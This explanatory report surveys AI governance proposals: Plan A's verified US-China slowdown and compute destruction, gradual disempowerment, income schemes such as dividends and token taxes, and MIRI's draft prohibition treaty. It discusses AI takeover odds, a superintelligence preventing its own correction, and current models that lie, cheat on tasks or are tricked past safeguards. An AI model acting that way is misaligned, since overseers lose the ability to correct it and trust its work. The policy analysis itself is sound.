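The authors think that a slowdown becomes dangerous after a decade or two, mainly because the agreement could end before anyone had solved the problem. Astral Codex Ten compares such an agreement with arms control treaties. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted for decades, but the last of them was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. If an AI agreement collapsed after countries had merely waited, they would resume the race hardly better prepared than before.

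Hidden chips set another limit. In the plan's main text, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. Alexander gives the group's estimate as 98.5% of existing chips located, which leaves 1.5% unaccounted for. If one country held all of the missing 1.5% and used it for a covert project, that project would be far slower than an open one, but it would not be subject to the ceiling and would progress every year that the others waited.

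A rough calculation shows how this limits the slowdown. Kokotajlo guesses that AI research with a tenth of the compute would go about three times slower. That is approximately

research speed ∝ (compute)^0.48.

By this rule, a project with 1.5% of the world's chips would work at about one seventh of the speed of a project that had them all. When the agreement begins in 2029, superintelligence is between one and two years away at full speed. At one seventh of that speed, two years of work would take about 15 years. With 5% of the chips it would take about 8 years, and with 0.5% about 25. The true periods could be shorter, because no single company has all the world's chips today and a covert project could learn from published research. They could also be longer, because the project would have to recruit scientists and stay hidden. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project's own estimate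 is somewhat more than a decade.

Better technology shortens the safe period further. If chips and algorithms keep improving, a model that now needs a data centre the size of a town may one day need only the computers of a university department. Inspectors could no longer be confident of finding every dangerous project, because a few scattered machines would be enough. Governments could delay these improvements by restricting ordinary computers and research, but Alexander thinks stopping them completely might require authoritarian measures or slowing the whole economy. He adds that delaying AI leaves humanity exposed for longer to dangers it could reduce, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

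Plan A would therefore use the slowdown for as much alignment research as possible, and its authors think that capable models will make the research more productive. This is also why they disagree with people who want an indefinite halt, which the scenario calls Plan S. They doubt that even a well-run halt would last much beyond a decade, and they expect it to produce less progress on alignment before it failed. Still, in the discussion of the announcement, Kokotajlo called a halt a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A.

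Plan A would let the pause continue for as long as alignment requires, but it also predicts that the agreement will become harder to keep over time. If alignment takes ten years, the agreement can last long enough. If it takes forty, governments must choose between releasing AI they do not trust and relying on inspections that no longer work. The hope in Plan A is that advanced AI will extend the time available by improving inspections, for instance with reliable lie detectors, but governments cannot count on such inventions when they sign the agreement.

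### Removing the reasons to race

Inspections let a government detect cheating by its rival, and Plan A is also meant to reduce what a country could gain by cheating. The US and China face the same ceiling, so neither can pull ahead while following the rules. China is behind and would benefit from being held level with the US. Because research is public, dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. In the scenario, the US receives 35% of the world's compute and robots, China 20% and all other countries 45%. The other countries have little say in the rules, but they get access to the models, data centres on their own territory and part of the income.

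The tie has to extend to the economy. Plan A predicts that AI and robots would make output grow faster than it ever has, even with the ceiling in place. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%, then after ten years the American economy would have grown about nine times as much as the Chinese, since (2.5 ÷ 2)^10 ≈ 9.3. A country that far ahead might not need superintelligence to defeat its rival. So the agreement also limits growth, and it confines the fastest AI-driven industry to special zones that all parties can monitor. Because it regulates factories as well as training runs, the plan is open to the charge of central planning.

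The chips that companies install while the agreement lasts create a further danger. Hamamoto's figures imply that the world has the equivalent of about 280 million H100s around the time of the inventory and 60 billion by 2034, more than 200 times as many. By Kokotajlo's rule of thumb, AI research on all these chips could go about 13 times faster than before. If the agreement broke down, a race that would once have taken a year might be over in about a month. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought has criticised the plan for piling up this "dry tinder".

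Plan A's remedy is mutually assured compute destruction. If the agreement ends, the data centres built under it are destroyed, and both sides return to roughly the compute they had at the start. The name recalls the Cold War doctrine that neither superpower would attack because both would be destroyed.

Plan A would give the US and China two ways to disable each other's new data centres. Each data centre would contain a kill switch that either government could operate. In case someone sabotaged the switches, the US would build its data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. In a crisis, each country could quickly move to seize the other's data centres, and the owner would destroy the chips first to prevent their capture. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the plan could work without this arrangement but would be riskier. He thinks that if the agreement collapsed,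 frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway, so he would rather give them a way to destroy the chips without starting a war.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that vulnerable data centres could make a crisis worse. Nuclear deterrence is comparatively stable because each side has weapons that would survive a first strike, but the data centres would not survive one. In a crisis, a government might seize its rival's data centres before losing its own, or destroy them needlessly because of a false alarm. Friedman also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient land rather than as countries with their own interests.

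Kokotajlo's comparison with missiles addresses part of this, since burning chips is plainly better than bombing them. But it leaves the danger that governments will be more willing to destroy chips if doing so is easy. The threat may also become less credible over time. In the story, by 2035 AI and robots do about 85% of the economy's work, measured by value. A government that pressed the switch then would wreck its own economy along with its rival's. Each side might therefore doubt that the other would press it, and a country that wanted to cheat could exploit that doubt.

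### Who would lose

The leading AI companies have the most to lose under Plan A. It would require them to publish their main advantage over competitors, their private knowledge of how to build better models. They would also have to share the frontier with dozens of rivals and wait for two governments to agree before training anything more capable. The proposal predicts that they will oppose it strongly and persuade themselves that whatever policy keeps them ahead is best for humanity. Weeks after the plan appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the employees' statement on pacing, which Kokotajlo found encouraging. But the statement only asked the US government to help create an option to slow down, whereas Plan A would take away much of what makes the companies valuable.

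The US government would give up its national lead, which officials across the political spectrum regard as a strategic asset. Parts of the government would object to letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres and Chinese engineers read American research. The authors reply that most Americans would gain from the agreement, because a lead in superintelligence would benefit whoever controlled it and might let a president or chief executive escape all restraint. They think almost everyone who worries about losing control of AI, or about others monopolising it, should prefer the agreement to a race.

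Customers would also lose some privacy. Their ordinary conversations would stay private, but operators would record the use of AI in dangerous fields, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics, and would have to keep at least some records for any frontier model. Although the slowdown would postpone superintelligence for a decade, most workers would still lose their jobs to AI during the 2030s. The government would pay them a citizen's dividend.

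### What the authors think of its chances

The authors do not expect governments to adopt their plan. Hamamoto reports that five of them put the chance between 3% and 15%, and all five consider a race the most likely course. Lifland, one of the five, compared what would happen if the US attempted each of several policies from early 2029. The table gives his median estimates and the range of the five authors' odds that each policy comes about. Its second column shows the time from AI that can automate coding to AI able to take over the world.

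| US policy | Time to dangerous AI | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | about 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| Sabotage China's AI programme and use the extra lead for safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| Slow down through domestic law | about 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| Let the leading company spend some of its lead on safety | about 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
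| Race, with a little safety work | about 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, though he is confident that Plan A beats the other four. The figures are judgements by people who designed one of the options, and no experiment could check them. Even the plan's supporters believe it would leave more than a one-in-four chance of an AI takeover. Kokotajlo, who is somewhat more hopeful, puts the risk of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone on Earth, but thinks every alternative is worse.

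Since July, following the Hugging Face break-in, Kokotajlo has raised his estimate of the chance that Plan A is adopted from 15% to 18% and lowered his estimate for a race from 30% to 20%. In the *80,000 Hours* interview, the range for Plan A "or something like it" was 5% to 20%. The wider definition explains some of the difference, since a verified slowdown with different rules on publication would presumably count.

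Even if governments sign the agreement, it has to last from 2029 to 2040, about as long as the authors would expect a halt to last. They hope Plan A would last longer than a halt because it gives governments growing wealth and better AI in the meantime. They designed the destruction of compute for the case in which the agreement fails.

### Assuming a wise government

The plan's odds are low partly because the US government in the story makes only good choices, while China and other countries act in their own interest and cheat when it benefits them. The American president proposes the right agreement at the right time, and the country keeps to it through the elections of 2032 and 2036. Alexander says America is wise by "narrative fiat", so the story is not evidence of whether the real government would act this way.

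Plan A defends its method as "scenario scrutiny". Many AI proposals sound sensible in general terms but prove unworkable when someone works out who would do what, in which year, and how others would respond. Writing the plan as a story forced its authors to find and answer such problems. For instance, the need to destroy compute becomes obvious only after one follows the growth in chips through several years of the story. Kokotajlo would like governments to go further and test AI policies as armed forces test battle plans, with opponents trying to defeat them.

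His example is the Battle of Midway in 1942. In one Japanese war game before the battle, the officer playing the Americans had a fleet waiting and destroyed the Japanese force. The planners dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans did not know they were coming, and then lost the battle in much the same way. The example supports careful testing, but it also shows the danger of ruling out a likely failure by assumption. Plan A has been tested against possible misbehavior by China but not by Washington, although the proposal describes poor decisions by governments and companies as the most worrying way for the plan to fail. Part of its answer is that AI advisers would help voters and officials choose well, which requires those advisers to be trustworthy already.

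A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement found such a gap. By 2028 in the story, the public fears AI and resents the companies, and candidates compete to offer dramatic solutions. The reader asked why no president takes over the companies, given that American law offers precedents. A plan that depends on many private companies in many countries would look very different if one government owned the leading ones.

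Kokotajlo told Alexander that he thought of Plan A as a floor, so that anyone who hears a politician's proposal for AI can ask where it would lead and whether that is as good as Plan A. The story was never meant to prove that the plan would happen. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists the complaints that the scenario confuses realistic prediction with aspiration and that nothing like it will ever happen. He tells people who think the plan is hopeless to work on an alternative. That is a fair challenge to critics who have no plan, but a detailed story can still make an unlikely path seem more likely than it is.

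In the Plan A story, almost nothing important happens until China agrees. The researcher Richard Ngo argued that this strengthens the harmful idea of a race with China, when neither country would win a race to build something it could not control. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo may be right. He now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules, which he expects to be easier politically and more persuasive to Beijing.

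The proposal's dates may be a bigger problem than its order of events. Its story starts the agreement in 2029, about a year before AI can automate coding, and Plan A says that covert projects become much more dangerous if governments start at a later stage of AI development. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project published a new forecast in which the intelligence explosion that the agreement is meant to prevent probably comes in 2027.

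## Preparing jobs, incomes and public institutions

Plan A would give governments about ten years to make AI trustworthy, but in its scenario most people lose their jobs during that time. Even a slow transition, with AI that does what its owners want, could leave ordinary people with little income and little say in how the world runs. Many planners therefore want to prepare jobs, incomes and public institutions as well as control the pace of the transition. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people could lose their influence without any AI rebelling.

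### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues argue that markets and governments serve people reasonably well today partly because people control them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people to function. Firms need workers and customers, while governments need taxpayers, officials and enough public consent to keep order. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People in rich countries can buy coffee, for example, because farmers and baristas want wages and customers have wages to spend.

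AI could gradually undo this arrangement. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved on to others, but AI may eventually do nearly all intellectual work. Firms would replace staff with AI because it needs no rest and firms can copy it as often as they like. Employing people also means paying payroll taxes and following safety rules, few of which apply to software. As wages shrink, workers could no longer threaten to strike, and customers would have less money to withhold. Governments would rely on taxes from AI profits instead of taxes from citizens' work, so they would have less reason to care what citizens want. Companies that grew rich from AI could also use some of that wealth to lobby for rules that let them replace more people.

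Competition drives this process at each stage, so it can continue without anyone wanting the result. A firm that requires human approval for every decision loses business to one that lets AI decide, and a country full of firms that require approval falls behind. People stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, which makes them easier to replace.

In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable, perhaps on government payments, but the economy increasingly serves purposes unrelated to them. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is rich. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction. They suggest some ways to slow the process but admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

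The political part of the argument is the most doubtful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Norway has stayed democratic while earning a great deal from oil. But both examples come from states that still need most adults to work, so they cannot show what would happen in a state that needed almost nobody to work. Norway was also a democracy before it found oil, which suggests that a country should decide who controls the wealth before it arrives.

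### Redesigning institutions before AI reaches them

In the summer of 2026, Weyl, Evans and White proposed "reverse alignment" in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. It would prepare laws, skills and organisations so that society can use AI safely and share the benefits, whereas alignment research works on the AI itself. They argue that even a perfectly aligned model could do serious harm in a court or government office that was not ready for it. Two of the three work at Microsoft and the third has a post at Google, and a coalition of 23 people contributed to the proposal.

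In workplaces, they want employers to reorganise work before adding AI to it. Factories gained much more from electricity when owners redesigned them around many small motors than when they just replaced a steam engine with an electric one. A hospital might likewise let AI handle records and supplies while a team of specialists forms around each patient. Schools would have to explicitly teach skills that students once picked up by writing essays, such as close reading and building an argument. They would test some skills without electronic help and separately test what students can achieve with AI.

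Support for people who lose their jobs also needs to be redesigned. American unemployment insurance suits mass layoffs at a single employer, but AI removes tasks a few at a time across thousands of firms. AI companies can see from their customers' requests which tasks are changing, and Weyl and colleagues want them to share that information with the agencies that plan training. Workers would carry digital credentials that employers in every state could read.

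The proposals for government are mainly about power. With AI, an official can investigate many more people and draft more rules. The labour this work once required protected the public from petty or vindictive cases. Weyl and colleagues therefore want permanent records of decisions made with AI, and free legal models that citizens can use to challenge those decisions. They also want legislatures to rebuild their own technical staff. The US Congress, for example, stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Weyl and colleagues also point to Taiwan, where trained civil servants in each ministry involve citizens while officials design and carry out policy.

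Redesign can do harm. India's digital identity and payment systems gave hundreds of millions of people access to banking, but failures in the biometric checks denied food rations and pensions to some of the poorest. Weyl and colleagues acknowledge these failures. They also concede that most "smart city" schemes disappointed, and that experts from different fields often disagree about which problem they are solving.

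Reverse alignment does more for people who work alongside AI than for people whom AI can fully replace. Organising a hospital team better keeps its members useful only while the hospital needs them. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute would therefore restrict the kind of AI that companies build. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. He would prevent the development of superintelligence and encourage powerful tools that lack at least one of the three, such as a model that designs medicines but does not act by itself. Developers of systems that combine all three would face the heaviest legal liability, while makers of narrower or more passive systems would get protection from it. Such tools still need someone to direct them, so people would keep some economic value. But the most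 profitable products of 2026 are general models that act as agents, so companies would give up much of their business under his programme.

### Preparing for many problems at once

Some planners worry more about how many decisions would arrive at once than about any single institution. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They reason that the world's total research effort now grows by less than 5% a year, while the intellectual work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as that done by humans. Once AI does about as much of this work as people do, their combined work would grow far faster than it ever has.

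To show what this would mean, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis. People would not think any faster, so it would be as if the century had happened at its normal speed with everyone awake for only 100 minutes a day.

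MacAskill and Moorhouse expect new weapons, and attempts by whoever controls the best AI to seize power, possibly before trustworthy superintelligence exists. They therefore reject the common view that only alignment needs solving because aligned AI would handle the other problems. Some agreements also become harder to reach with time, because rivals have more reason to promise to share power while none of them knows who will end up with it.

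Under this proposal, several kinds of preparation would start now. Democratic countries would spread data centres and chip production among themselves, so that no single government or company could control access. Governments would remove rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use advanced AI, and build AI tools for negotiation and advice. Lawyers would begin work on unfamiliar questions, such as whether digital minds should have rights and who may claim resources in space. Many of these measures need different people from alignment research, and several would be useful whichever problem came first. This is a reply to the objection that they distract from alignment, since nothing else will matter if AI destroys humanity.

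### The citizen's dividend

Plan A has the largest proposal for replacing wages. In the scenario, the US government pays every American adult a citizen's dividend of $45,000 in 2032, rising to about $1 million in 2035. By 2040 the minimum income is $10 million. These are Hamamoto's figures for the current version, in 2025 dollars. Hamamoto first reported $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, but corrected both after rereading the scenario.

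The money comes from the fees that companies pay for permits under Plan A's limits on chips and robots. Since companies want far more than the limits allow, they will pay a high price. The government then distributes most of these fees, according to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*

A rough calculation shows how much growth the dividend needs. The United States has about 270 million adults, so $45,000 each would cost about $12 trillion, or 40% of what the country produced in 2025. At $1 million each, the cost would be $270 trillion, about nine times the country's 2025 output. Suppose the economy produced $35 trillion in 2031. Even if the dividend then took everything the country made, output would have to grow by about 67% a year to cover the 2035 payment:

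(270 ÷ 35)^(1/4) ≈ 1.67.

Plan A assumes growth of this order. American output grows by about 50% in 2032, and a reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote in which world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of about 70% a year. The sums are also a poor guide to living standards, because a million dollars would buy many robots but perhaps not a house by the sea. Plan A expects automation to make manufactured goods and intellectual work very cheap, while land and other things in fixed supply become more expensive.

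As the Windfall Trust newsletter *Brief #14* explains, these results depend on Plan A's strong assumptions that AI will soon replace human researchers and that work people want from other people, such as care or live performance, adds almost nothing to output. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind doubts that AI will spread through the economy so quickly or that permit fees alone could pay for so much welfare. Hamamoto quotes James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, who seriously doubts that 50% growth in one year is anything but "science fantasy". The AI Futures Project calls its economic figures uncertain but is confident that AI will transform the economy.

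Even if the money arrives, it will not be shared evenly between countries. In Plan A, the US government sends adults in most other countries an average of $1,200 each in 2032 and about $9,000 in 2035. An American would receive about 37 times as much in 2032 and about 110 times as much in 2035. Plan A excludes China from these payments because it has an AI boom of its own. It describes the imbalance as a concession to political reality and does not defend it as fair. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova argues for a global dividend system, in which a permanent institution would be responsible for sharing AI wealth between countries.

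### Incomes if change is slower

Many economists expect AI to change incomes much less. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think AI's abilities are already exploding but the economy will take a long time to use them. They suggest growth of 4% to 5% a year for the next 10 to 15 years and consider more than 10% extremely unlikely. On their view, Plan A's dividend is out of reach, but a much smaller scheme might be enough.

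Workers' total income is GDP multiplied by labour's share of it, so workers can receive a smaller share and still earn more if GDP grows enough. In *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) compares growth of 2% a year without AI to growth of 5% with it. After ten years, the economy with AI is about 34% larger, since (1.05 ÷ 1.02)^10 ≈ 1.34. Labour's share could then fall from 60% to about 45%, and workers as a group would still earn as much as they would have without AI. With growth of 10% a year, the share could fall to about 28% over the same period.

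Tabarrok's calculation is about workers as a group, and an electrician's rising wages do not help a translator who has lost all her clients. The calculation also does not address the concerns of Kulveit and colleagues, who care about bargaining power as well as income. If labour's share falls to 28%, workers may be richer than before, but employers and governments may need them less.

Governments would also need other sources of revenue. Price and Suresh (2026), in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, simulated US federal finances and found them highly vulnerable to AI that displaces workers. The effect on revenue depends on whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies can charge monopoly prices. If competition forces the companies to sell AI at cost, customers gain from low prices but there is little profit to tax.

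A basic income, meaning a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, may need less technical progress than Plan A assumes. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) uses a theoretical model to estimate that AI would need to be five to six times as productive as existing automation. At that level, AI profits could fund a basic income worth 11% of GDP even if no new jobs appeared. At 2025 output, that would be about $12,000 a year for each American adult. Raising the public share of AI profits from 15% to about 33% would halve the productivity required, but only if AI companies did not relocate or avoid paying the higher share.

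AI companies have proposed several schemes. Anthropic's depends on the unemployment rate. At about 5%, the government would open investment accounts for children, young adults and workers at risk. The accounts would hold shares in AI businesses, and their owners could withdraw money when changing careers. Workers forced into lower-paid jobs could receive wage insurance. At about 10%, unemployment benefits would automatically last longer. If unemployment passed its historical peaks, payments would begin to resemble a basic income, and taxes would shift from work to consumption, capital gains and the use of AI. Anthropic would also support a slowdown if people were losing jobs faster than the economy could adjust, provided it applied to every company.

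Windfall Trust criticizes this scheme because the government would pay most of the cost and Anthropic had not promised to give the public any of its own shares. It also says the unemployment rate could rise too late to give useful warning. Graduates who give up looking for work do not count as unemployed, so a fall in hiring would probably be an earlier sign.

Google DeepMind's *Economic Policy for AGI* compares 24 policies and favors a negative income tax, introduced in phases and supported by industrial policy. Under such a tax, the government pays people who earn less than a set threshold and reduces the payment as they earn more. If the payment were half the gap between a person's earnings and a $30,000 threshold, someone with no earnings would receive $15,000 and someone earning $20,000 would receive $5,000. A negative income tax costs less than paying everyone and still rewards work.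 Automated agents did the comparison, so the ranking depends partly on how well they judge economic policy.

OpenAI's Sam Altman has proposed giving people a small share of the wealth that AI creates, and the company was reportedly offering the Trump administration a 5% stake, according to Benzinga. Alex Bores, a Democratic candidate for Congress in New York, wants an "AI dividend" if AI displaces workers on a large scale, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). Political groups backed by the AI industry were spending heavily to defeat him. An adviser to Senator Sanders responded to OpenAI's proposals by asking for an end to such spending against candidates who run on these policies, according to Quartz's *OpenAI’s policy roadmap proposes ways to share AI wealth and support workers*.

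Ownership would give people more power than cash. A future government can cut a monthly payment, and people who depend on it may have little to bargain with. An analysis by the research group Epoch AI argues that citizens have more control if they own shares, directly or through a public fund that votes on their behalf. It also considers giving people switches to disable some of the equipment they own. The problem is most serious in Plan A, where the proportion of Americans with jobs falls from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038. Plan A's dividend would make those without jobs rich, but they would depend on voters, courts and officials to keep it going.

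### What has happened to young workers so far

Young people's employment is a useful early sign of AI's effect on jobs because employers can stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, Stanford, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total employment.

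Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else, such as a weak economy, may explain much of the decline. In American data described by Windfall Trust, firms that used AI intensively increased their early-career staff by 10% to 12% compared with similar firms that adopted it more slowly. But AI may not have caused the increase, because growing firms may buy more AI. These firms may also be taking business and jobs from competitors.

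The French and American findings are consistent with employers keeping their existing staff and recruiting fewer beginners. This justifies better hiring statistics, help for people entering work, and benefit systems that can expand quickly, all of which governments can prepare before they know who is right about growth. The case for paying a large basic income immediately is weak, because the findings do not show that the economy is running out of work.

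Waiting for clearer evidence before doing even this much would be risky, because employment data arrive months late and reflect the effects of older models, while laws and training programmes take years to set up. Nearly 200 economists and technology leaders signed a letter, coordinated by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, warning that AI could cause job losses, though it could also raise living standards. The signatories included Daron Acemoglu, a prominent sceptic about AI's economic effects.

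### Which protections would drive investment away

A country that taxes AI heavily, or stops employers from replacing staff, may lose investment to one that does neither. This risk depends on whether a company can avoid the tax or restriction by moving.

Taxes on AI profits and fees for chips or robots are the easiest to avoid, since a company can put its next data centre in another country. Plan A's permit fees avoid this problem because the United States, China and most other countries apply the limits together. If one country charged such fees alone, companies would probably move their robot factories abroad, so the citizen's dividend depends on the international agreement as well as on extraordinary growth.

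Laws that protect jobs are also costly in industries that face foreign competition. A car maker that must keep workers its rivals have replaced will have higher costs than those rivals. Schools and hospitals have few foreign competitors, so protecting jobs there drives away less investment, though taxpayers may pay more for the same service.

A tax on AI use is harder to escape. In *Token Taxes*, Irwin, Wu and Barez propose a charge on each sale of AI output, which companies measure in small units of text called tokens. The customer's country would collect it, wherever the data centre is, so even a country with no AI industry could raise money this way. Congressman Greg Casar, writing in The American Prospect, wants such a tax to slow job losses and fund a public jobs programme like Franklin Roosevelt's. But the tax would raise costs for local firms that use AI, including exporters whose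 foreign rivals don't pay it. A firm could also avoid the tax by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own chips.

General consumption taxes avoid most of these difficulties because they apply to imports as well as local goods, and exporters can usually claim them back. These taxes take a larger share of income from the poor, so a government would need to return enough of the revenue in payments to offset this. A public fund that buys shares in AI companies at the market price need not deter investors either, though it needs initial funding. Requiring the companies to hand over shares for free would work like any other tax on them.

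Some preparations would help a country compete. Better schools, retraining and portable credentials let firms find people who can use AI well. Officials who understand AI can approve useful projects sooner, and workers with wage insurance have less reason to resist new technology. A government can do all of this alone, without an agreement between the United States and China.

These measures recover their cost only while people add something to what AI can do. If AI comes to do nearly all work without them, people's incomes will depend on taxing or owning capital, and a country that acts alone risks driving that capital away. Governments would need to agree with each other on shared taxes or broad ownership. Voters can press for such agreements more effectively while employers and treasuries still depend on their work.

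## The case for prohibition

People who favour prohibition doubt that anybody could control a superintelligence. If they are right, building one would be fatal even if governments had prepared for the loss of jobs with retraining, dividends and shared ownership.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has turned this view into a draft treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) begin with how companies make models. An automated process shapes a model's behaviour by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and nobody understands those numbers well enough to explain a particular choice or edit them to give the model a chosen goal. Developers still cannot reliably stop their models from lying, cheating on tasks or obeying users who trick them into ignoring safeguards, and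 aligning a superintelligence would be much harder.

Developers might get only one attempt at building a safe superintelligence. Engineers usually learn from accidents, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals could prevent people from correcting it. Some of the hardest problems may appear only once AI is that capable, so researchers could not safely practise solving them beforehand.

The argument does not require certainty about disaster. In a 2023 survey at leading AI conferences, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators refuse risks hundreds of times smaller. But the survey answers are opinions, and the failures of current models show only that alignment is unsolved today. Both are better reasons to delay superintelligence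 than to give it up forever.

Prohibitionists also think a clear, fixed limit is easier to maintain than one that rises in steps. Nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained, so under a rising limit officials must repeatedly judge whether the next step is safe, while companies press them to approve it. A ban on training models above a fixed size leaves much less to argue about.

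### Three kinds of ban

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. A superintelligence that scientists considered safe would therefore still be prohibited if the public did not want it.

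More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety described the statement. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, among them. The sentence does not explain who would decide that scientists agree, or which countries' publics count. People who sign it can also differ about how much AI development to stop. Proposals for prohibition take three forms:

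- A conditional ban on superintelligence, as in the statement, would let companies keep improving their models below that level.
- A halt to frontier training would stop companies from making general-purpose models more capable than they are now. The MIRI treaty would do this.
- A permanent ban would never let development resume. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, attribute to the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne the argument that human survival may require one. Some campaigners would also have governments destroy the general-purpose models that already exist.

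A ban on superintelligence is hard to enforce without a broader halt. The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and no inspector could test for that ability safely. Nobody knows how much further training would produce it, so Scher and colleagues would stop development well short of it. The last stage of their plan is to build superintelligence safely, so they do not want the ban to be permanent.

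### The draft treaty

The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council. They would be its only initial members, and it would act only by consensus. A technical body under the council would run inspections and adjust the rules. The main limits would be on the number of arithmetic operations a company uses to train a model.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
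| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Advance report, approved methods only, and written consent from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Prohibited |

These limits are strict, since companies had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could permit larger runs for uses it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine.

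Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move into a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. The size follows from the training limits. An H100 performs about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second, so 16 of them would reach the monitored level in

10^22 ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 630,000 seconds,

or about a week. They would need two years to reach the prohibited level. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could do it in under three hours.

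Limits on computation would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after five years of research, a training run of 10^24 operations could produce a model that once required about 240 times as many. A single invention can also bring a sudden jump. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought about two years' worth of progress at once.

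The treaty would therefore restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would ban some of this work and supervise the rest. Countries would have to stop people from funding, publishing or even teaching the banned research. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI, and a small group looking for an entirely new method might need only ordinary computers.

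A country suspected of cheating would have 24 hours to admit inspectors to a site. The council must approve each of these inspections by consensus, so under the draft's wording China or the United States could block an inspection of its own territory. Each could still detect cheating by the other through its intelligence services and through whistleblowers, whom the treaty protects, and blocking an inspection would look like an admission of cheating.

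Penalties would start with sanctions. As a last resort, countries could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities of anyone trying to build superintelligence, even in countries that had not joined. Members would agree not to retaliate. A member could leave with a year's notice, but only after giving up or disabling its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent for using force. But Iran has no nuclear weapons, and the threat would be far less believable against China or the United States, which do have them and whose compliance matters most.

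### Getting there, and what it would cost

Scher and colleagues admit that neither government is ready to sign. They sketch six stages as one possible route:

1. The two presidents make a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries begin tracking chips.
2. They exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems each year and warn each other before large training runs.
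3. They negotiate limits and test ways to check them.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments use the time to work on alignment, unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.
6. The world builds superintelligence with the solutions they have found.

Restrictions might end once alignment research had a record of success over several years and experts agreed that its methods worked. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a single development project under global supervision.

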